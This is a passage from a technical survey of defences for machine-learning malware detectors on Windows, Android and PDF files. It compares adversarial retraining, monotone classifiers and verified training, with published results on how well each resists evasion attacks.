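relative robustness = (robustness after training − robustness before) / (100% − robustness before)

In the Windows malware results above, retraining on AIMED removed 80% of the remaining weakness (19 of 23.75 percentage points), and retraining on the constrained MoEvA2 removed none.

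By this measure, hardening worked better with the smaller feature set, Ramda, than with Drebin. Bostani and colleagues trained neural networks on JSMA with 20 different limits on the number of changes. With Ramda features, 17 of the 20 networks exceeded 50% robustness to the greedy attacker, compared with 12 with Drebin features. A linear SVM trained on EvadeDroid had a reported robustness to the same attacker of 31.7% with Ramda and 0.5% with Drebin. They attribute the difference to a training attack being able to explore more of a small space.

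The PDF detectors fit this pattern loosely. After free-feature retraining, Hidost and PDFRate-R were both more robust to EvadeML than SL2013, which has far more features. But the detectors' features also measure different things, so the number of features may not explain the difference in robustness.

Using a small feature set also reduces detection performance. Before any hardening, the neural network's F1 score was 88.9 with Drebin and 82.8 with Ramda. That six-point drop is larger than the network's drop in any of the training runs in the table.

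Several results depended heavily on settings that a defender might choose casually. A decision tree trained on PGD with a limit of 50 changes withstood the greedy attacker 58.1% of the time, while one trained with a limit of 55 did so 18.8% of the time. Raising the limit to between 100 and 800 for the Drebin models brought little or no benefit and sometimes made them less robust. In the PDF study, by contrast, the stronger simulated attacker produced the better detector, possibly because EvadeML had no set limit on how many features it could change, whereas Bostani and colleagues kept the test attacks at lower limits while raising the defender's.

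Drops like the decision tree's are hard to interpret because Bostani and colleagues chose to fix the random seed rather than repeat each run. They note that the same model's F1 score can vary between runs with the same settings. Chance could therefore explain part of the fall from 58.1% to 18.8%, but it is much less likely to explain the gap between 0.3% and 48.4%.

Limiting the number of changed features is also a questionable way to model a real attacker. SecSVM forces an attacker to change more features. In their original experiments, Pierazzi and colleagues did this by inserting more code, and they evaded SecSVM with every app their program managed to build. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app, although Scano and colleagues later had trouble getting such apps to run, so the attack may have been less practical than this suggests. A model that withstands 50 changed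 features may be no safer in practice if the attacker can change 100 with nearly the same effort.

On Android, Bostani and colleagues found that robustness often rose with the share of malware they attacked during training. Dyrmishi and colleagues, however, concluded that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, no amount of computation will change that. The two results are compatible because Dyrmishi and colleagues' additional Windows malware examples came from attacks on different files but kept changing the same byte frequencies. On Android, min-max training kept producing new examples against the current model, so more examples could also cover more kinds of weakness.

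### A competition that scored vectors and real apps separately

A competition at SaTML 2025, a conference on secure machine learning, tested Android malware detectors in both ways. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the rules and their winning entry. The detectors were trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on 1,250 malicious and 5,000 benign apps from 2020 to 2022. To qualify, a detector had to flag no more than 1% of the benign apps.

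In the feature-space track, the attacker knew the Drebin features, saw the detector's scores and could change up to 100 features. In the real-app track, the attacker modified working apps under the same limit but didn't know the detector or its features. The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught.

| Detector | No attack | Attack on vectors | Attack on real apps |
|---|---|---|---|
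| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin (linear SVM) | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust relies on neural networks adversarially trained on feature vectors. The attack used in training can add features but cannot remove those whose removal could break the app. This is close to the approach in the PDF study, with add-only features instead of fixed ones. The attack on real apps lowered DeepTrust's detection rate by less than one percentage point, but the attack on vectors still got four-fifths of the malware past it.

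This is encouraging for feature-space training, but the attacker in the real-app track had to build a working app and also knew much less than the attacker in the other track. The results don't show whether the gap between the tracks comes from one of these differences or both. DeepTrust was also not an official entrant in the real-app track, so its 77.7% comes from an evaluation outside the competition.

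Part of DeepTrust's robustness also comes from its design rather than from adversarial training. It passes each app through a sequence of networks, and only one of them supplies the final score, so an attacker who has nearly fooled one network may suddenly face the score of another. In a separate experiment, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training without this sequence. Training raised a network's detection rate from 15% to 31% when the attacker could change 25 features, and from 5% to 10% when the attacker could change 100. The false positive rate also rose, from 0.4% to 1.1%, so part of the gain may come from the detector flagging more apps in general, whether malicious or not. They don't report the separate effect of training for attacks on real apps.

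The two tracks also ranked the other detectors differently. C-PCT, a neural network designed to be updated as malware changes, caught almost nothing in the feature-space track, far less than SecSVM. On real apps, it caught three times as much as SecSVM. Someone choosing between them by robustness to edited vectors would have picked the wrong one for this attacker.

### Which conditions separate success from failure

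The explanation with the most support is that retraining works when the simulated and real attacks change overlapping sets of features. Retraining worked for botnets, where both attacks mainly changed the same numeric feature, and failed for Windows malware, where the simulated attack never changed the imports. The Android comparisons also support this explanation. In the PDF study, the simulated attacker's changes probably included most of the changes EvadeML makes.

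Adversarial examples need not be realizable for retraining to stop real attacks, and realizable examples don't guarantee that it will. Retraining on JSMA's vectors, which were generated without regard to the constraints on real apps, protected a neural network against two real attacks, while retraining on MoEvA2's vectors, which satisfied every known constraint, did not protect a random forest against any of the real attacks tested. Realizable examples do seem to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs, especially for simple models.

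The benefit of fixing features has hardly been tested outside PDFs. The nearest equivalent is the comparison of MoEvA2 with and without constraints, in which both versions failed. That is weak evidence about fixed features, because an attack that concentrates on byte frequencies will miss the imports whether or not 141 other features are fixed.

The roles of budget, repetition and the number of features are still conjecture. Giving MoEvA2 the same budget as AIMED and running the full retraining loop would show whether the malware failure was due to the constraints or to a weak search. Repeating both versions on a detector with a few hundred features would show whether the number of features matters.

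Defenders can act before those experiments are done, because AIMED can produce 100 real evasions in little more than an hour. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest using a small set of real examples to steer a faster attack in the same direction. Even without such an attack, comparing the features that AIMED and MoEvA2 changed would have shown, before anyone retrained the forest, that MoEvA2 did not change the imports.

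## Building the restriction into the classifier

Retraining fixes the evasions that a search finds. A defender can instead choose a classifier whose form rules out a class of evasions, however well the attacker searches. The best-studied version assumes that the attacker can add features to a file but not remove any. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which nine out of ten studies of attacks on PDF detectors fit this description.

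### A score that never falls

Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is smaller in x′ than in x. A classifier is monotone if x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). Suppose it flags every file with a score of at least τ. The proof that additions can't evade it takes two lines:

1. The attacker only adds features, so any file z′ made from z satisfies φ(z) ≤ φ(z′).
2. If the classifier flags z, then f(φ(z′)) ≥ f(φ(z)) ≥ τ, so it flags z′ too.

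The argument holds for any number of additions, including ones the defender never thought of, and for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. It also holds when an attack creates side-effect features, which are hard to predict in simulation, as long as they are additions too.

The simplest monotone classifier is a linear one without negative weights. Fleshman and colleagues train it as usual, but set any negative weight to zero after each step. The same method works for neural networks with suitable layers, and some software for boosted trees (large sums of small decision trees) has a setting that enforces monotonicity.

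In the earlier three-feature example, embedded fonts would need a negative weight, so they get a weight of zero. The missing-author feature must also be dropped, because an attacker can set it to 0 by adding an author. Only JavaScript is left, so the detector flags exactly the files that contain it. Retraining with JavaScript fixed produced the same rule.

### The price of ignoring harmless features

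A monotone classifier cannot treat anything in a file as evidence that the file is harmless. Benign files still influence training, since they determine how much suspicious content a file needs before the detector flags it.

A benign file that has all the features of a malicious one therefore scores at least as high. As with fixed features, the defender must either miss the malware or accept a false alarm. The defender faces this choice with any classifier that attackers cannot evade by adding features, because an attacker could make the malware match the benign file by adding the features it lacks.

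Fleshman and colleagues measured the cost on 80,000 Windows programs, using two detectors that read a program's raw bytes:

| Detector | Evasion by additions | Malware caught, no attack | AUC, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| Neural network, non-negative | 0.6% | 88.8% | 95.3% |
| Linear model on byte sequences | 100% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Linear model, non-negative | 0% | 88.5% | 95.5% |

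The restriction also made spam filters less accurate. On one collection of emails, adding seven well-chosen words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The non-negative filter was immune to this attack, but its accuracy on unmodified mail fell from 96.5% to 82.6%.

The 0.6% in the table should have been zero. The network reads a fixed number of bytes and fills the rest of a short file with a padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data were smaller on average, so the network learned to treat padding as weak evidence that a file was malicious. Appending content replaced some of the padding, which lowered the score, and random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. The classifier was monotone, but the first line of the proof didn't hold, because padding was itself a feature and adding bytes removed it.

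### Features that only go up

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, put most of their effort into that first line. They went through the features of a Windows malware detector and asked in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. They dropped those that can easily go both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and rebuilt others:

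- A valid signature from a trusted company suggests a harmless program. Attackers can strip a signature but can't easily obtain one, so the feature is 1 if the signature is missing.
- A program can load the same library in two ways, and an attacker can switch between them. A single feature records whether the program loads it at all.
- Counts become a series of yes-or-no features, such as "opened at least 32 files".

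The last of these would also help with the JavaScript count in PDFRate-R, where a fixed value made little sense. An attacker who adds scripts can only switch more of the features on.

At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of new malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector with all the features. The monotone constraint accounts for only part of this loss, because Incer and colleagues also discarded about half of the 200,000 features.

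*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to logs of what a program does as it runs. A log only grows, and a monotonic model's score never falls as entries are added, so malware can't lower its score by adding harmless activity.

### Detectors that are certifiably robust by design

The 2025 study *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* generalizes the argument from additions to any set M of permitted changes. A detector is robust if no sequence of changes from M can turn a "malicious" label into a "benign" one. A monotone classifier is enough for this if its features are also monotone, meaning that no change in M lowers any of them.

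The study also proves a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features. The detector's own label can serve as the only feature, with 1 for malicious. By the definition of robustness, no change in M can turn the 1 into a 0, and the classifier simply outputs this feature. The theorem therefore shows that suitable features exist whenever a robust detector does, but not how to find them.

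The study tries three ways of finding these features. One is to pick them by hand, which gives 40 features, including the number of sections in a program and signs of tampering such as a removed signature. Another is an automatic method that starts with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, and keeps only those whose values never fell in 1,033 adversarial examples.

The third method, ERDALT, learns new features as weighted sums of the old ones. Suppose an attacker can replace one system call with an equivalent one. This lowers the first call's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1, but their sum stays the same, so the sum is safe to use. Li and Vorobeychik recommend the same merged feature, but ERDALT learns it from examples. In general, ERDALT trains a linear layer L so that no entry of L(δ) is negative, where δ is the effect of a change on the feature vector. Because L is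 linear, the effect of several changes is the sum of their separate effects, so no sequence of them can lower a learned feature. A monotone network then classifies using the learned features.

The proof for ERDALT requires that the set of possible δ be finite and that the defender know all of them. This is a strong assumption because side effects vary between programs.

The researchers ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs per detector, with a minute for each attack. Robustness is the share of programs for which all eight failed.

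| Features | Classifier | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 hand-picked | boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 hand-picked | monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER, automatic selection | boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| EMBER, automatic selection | monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| EMBER, learned sums (ERDALT) | monotone network | 93.0% | 96.0% |

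On the full EMBER set, the monotone constraint reduced the AUC and did not improve robustness. Many EMBER features are proportions, such as the share of a program's text made up of a certain character, and an attacker can lower a proportion by adding other text.

Most of the robustness came from choosing better features. With the automatically selected features, ordinary boosted trees also resisted every attack, and their AUC was seven points higher than that of the monotone version. But they have no proof of robustness, and a one-minute attack is a weak test. Adversarial training on the same 1,033 examples kept the full AUC of about 97.6% and stopped roughly 95% of the attacks, so a defender who doesn't need a guarantee may well prefer it.

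### Monotone multiple-instance learning on Android

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduces the loss of accuracy by constraining only the last step of the classifier. Its detector, MalSets, uses multiple-instance learning, which labels a bag of items by the most informative items in it. Here the bag is an Android app, and the items are the text strings that the Drebin extractor finds, such as names of permissions and system functions.

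MalSets scores an app in three steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder and a small neural network turn each string into 200 numbers.
2. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest number that any string in the app produced.
3. A linear classifier without negative weights adds these maxima up into a score.

Suppose there are two positions, and one string gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.2, 0.4). The app's maxima are then (0.9, 0.4). Adding strings can raise these maxima but never lower them, and the last step never lowers the score when a maximum rises. The network in the first step can therefore have any weights, including negative ones. In an ordinary neural network, the first layer sums the contributions of all the features, so harmless features can cancel suspicious ones unless the weights in every layer are non-negative.

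MalSets can also use strings that were not in its training data. In the test data, 85% of the distinct strings did not occur in the training year, and the usual list of 10,000 features covered only about 27% of a typical app's strings. A detector that uses more of each app's strings is less likely to find all of a malicious app's features in a harmless one. Herzog and colleagues count this problem in 32% of the malware when the detector uses the usual list and 3% when it uses all strings.

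The detectors were trained on Google Play apps from 2021, tested on apps from 30 later months, and updated each month with 400 newly labeled apps. Five attacks could each insert up to 100 pieces of harmless code. The strongest was Pierazzi and colleagues' greedy attack, adapted to the new design.

They also let the attacked apps enter the monthly updates, which amounts to a form of adversarial retraining. One attacker stopped as soon as the detector labeled an app benign. The other continued until the app looked too harmless to be among the 400. The last two columns give the results for these attackers in that order.

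| Detector | F1, no attack | Greedy attack success | F1 with attacked apps in updates | Greedy attack success with attacked apps in updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, unconstrained last step | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 / 30.3 | 24.5% / 24.5% |
| DRMD, best earlier detector | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 / 34.1 | 26.0% / 20.7% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 / 38.4 | 0% / 0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 / 23.9 | 0% / 0% |

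MalSets is far better than earlier monotone detectors, but the guarantee lowers its F1 by almost 10 points compared with its own unconstrained version. The unconstrained version loses this advantage under attack. The two are about level against the attacker who stops early, since their scores of 38.4 and 36.7 differ by less than the usual variation between training runs, and MalSets is clearly ahead against the more patient attacker.

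The design of the network probably matters more than its ability to read unseen strings. A version of MalSets with a fixed list of 100,000 features and no text encoder reached an F1 of 40.5, while monotone boosted trees with an equally long list reached 28.2.

Herzog and colleagues calculated how the inserted code would change the features but did not build the modified apps. This matters less than usual for the monotone detectors, because the zeros follow from the proof.

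### Verified training for PDF detectors

To defend against deletions as well, a defender can train a network to withstand a limited set of changes and then prove, file by file, that it does. Chen and colleagues did this for PDF detectors that use Hidost's structural paths as features.

They needed a limit that fits how PDFs work, because adding pages is a trivial edit but can switch on more than a thousand features. They define the distance between two PDFs as the number of branches directly under the root that differ. Adding any number of pages changes one branch, so the distance is 1. Their data contain 42 possible branches.

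The main guarantee is that a malicious PDF stays flagged if an attacker either inserts anything into any one branch or deletes anything from any one branch. The attacker may even delete the branch that holds the malicious script. The defender relies on the other branches staying unchanged, rather than on any particular feature being fixed.

To prove this for a file, the method replaces each feature the attacker can change with the range from 0 to 1, then computes the range of outputs each unit of the network can produce. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 2, where x₁ is 1 and the attacker controls x₂. Its output lies between 1 and 4. Computing these ranges through the whole network gives a lower limit on the malware score. If the detector would still classify a file with that score as malicious, no permitted change can evade it. The method never verifies a file that a permitted change could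 disguise, but because the ranges may be wider than necessary, it sometimes fails to verify a file that no permitted change could disguise.

Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed from the same ranges. Adversarial training instead uses the loss from the best attack it can find, which may be lower than the true worst-case loss. The table shows the share of malicious test files for which the method could prove each property.

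| Detector | Insertion, one branch | Deletion, one branch | Insertion anywhere | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 0% | 90.3% | 0% | 0.07% |
| Adversarially retrained | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 0.15% |
| Verified for one branch | 91.9% | 99.7% | 0% | 0.56% |
| Verified for one branch and for insertion anywhere | 99.0% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 1.89% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 99.0% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 1.78% |

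A gradient attack limited to inserting into one branch failed against the adversarially retrained detector on 84.6% of the files, so the detector's zero doesn't mean that every file evaded it. A better attack might succeed on the files where this one failed.

Chen and colleagues then ran attacks that went beyond the guarantee. A stronger version of EvadeML evaded both the unhardened detector and the one verified for one branch with every seed. Evading the unhardened detector took at most 133 feature changes, while evading the verified one took up to 475. Needing more changes hinders an attacker only if changes are hard to make, and this attack searches for them automatically.

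The same attack made little progress against the monotone detector because it kept deleting the malicious script. So the researchers added an edit that moves the script to another place where the PDF reader will still run it. A single move got about 70% of the seeds past the monotone detector, and eventually all of them evaded it. An attack that combined moving the script with spreading changes over many branches got 56% of the seeds past the detector with all three properties after three weeks.

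### How the alternatives compare with retraining

Fixed-feature retraining stops when a search finds no new evasions of the training files. The monotone proof covers every addition to every file the detector flags, including files outside the training set. Verified training gives a proof for each file separately, and some files fail the check. None of these guarantees covers malware that the detector misses when it is unmodified. Incer and colleagues' detector missed 38% of unmodified malware, and the 0% attack success against MalSets counts only malware that the detector had caught.

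If attackers are not restricted as assumed, a monotone detector can fail badly. It ignores everything that looks harmless, so its decision may depend on a few suspicious features, and an attacker may be able to evade it by removing or hiding them. In the PDF experiments, the monotone detector could withstand arbitrary deletions from one branch for only 7.7% of the files, compared with at least 90.3% for a network with no hardening. Many of those deletions would break the malware, but moving the script did not. The proof also does not cover DroidBreaker's renaming and encryption on Android, or packing, which compresses or encrypts a whole program. Herzog and colleagues exclude hiding and removal from their tests.

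A detector retrained with fixed features may degrade less sharply here, as PDFRate-B's resistance to the custom attack suggests. But the Android experiments with half the capability set showed that it is much weaker than a monotone detector against additions it was not trained on.

Attackers may sometimes be able to change a feature that they usually cannot. Microsoft describes ransomware called LockerGoga that its developers signed with a certificate from a trusted authority. Incer and colleagues count signatures only from companies with a long record of harmless software. A newly obtained certificate would therefore not help an attacker, but a key stolen from one of those companies would.

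The evidence on monotone detectors at low false positive rates is discouraging. In one of Incer and colleagues' tests, the monotone detector caught 59% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.75%, 46% at 0.33% and 37% at 0.24%, while the ordinary detector caught 59% at 0.34%. All of these rates are above the 0.1% limit for detectors in production. The verified PDF detectors also exceed that limit, with about 15 false alarms on 2,698 benign files for the one-branch guarantee and 51 for the guarantee that includes insertion anywhere. Fixed-feature retraining should do better at low false positive rates because the detector can still use harmless features, but the PDF study doesn't establish how robust it is at those rates.

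A defender can combine a monotone detector with an ordinary one. Incer and colleagues flag a program if either detector flags it. This combination caught 73% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.1%, and additions could not hide the 56% that the monotone detector caught by itself. A retrained detector could replace the ordinary one. Microsoft has run monotone models alongside other models in Defender, its antivirus product, since late 2018, and says that one of them blocks malware that the others miss on about 200,000 devices a month. But it combines all the scores in a further model, so an attacker could use additions to lower the other scores enough to outweigh the monotone one. The either-or rule preserves the monotone detector's guarantee, but false alarms from both detectors count toward the same limit.
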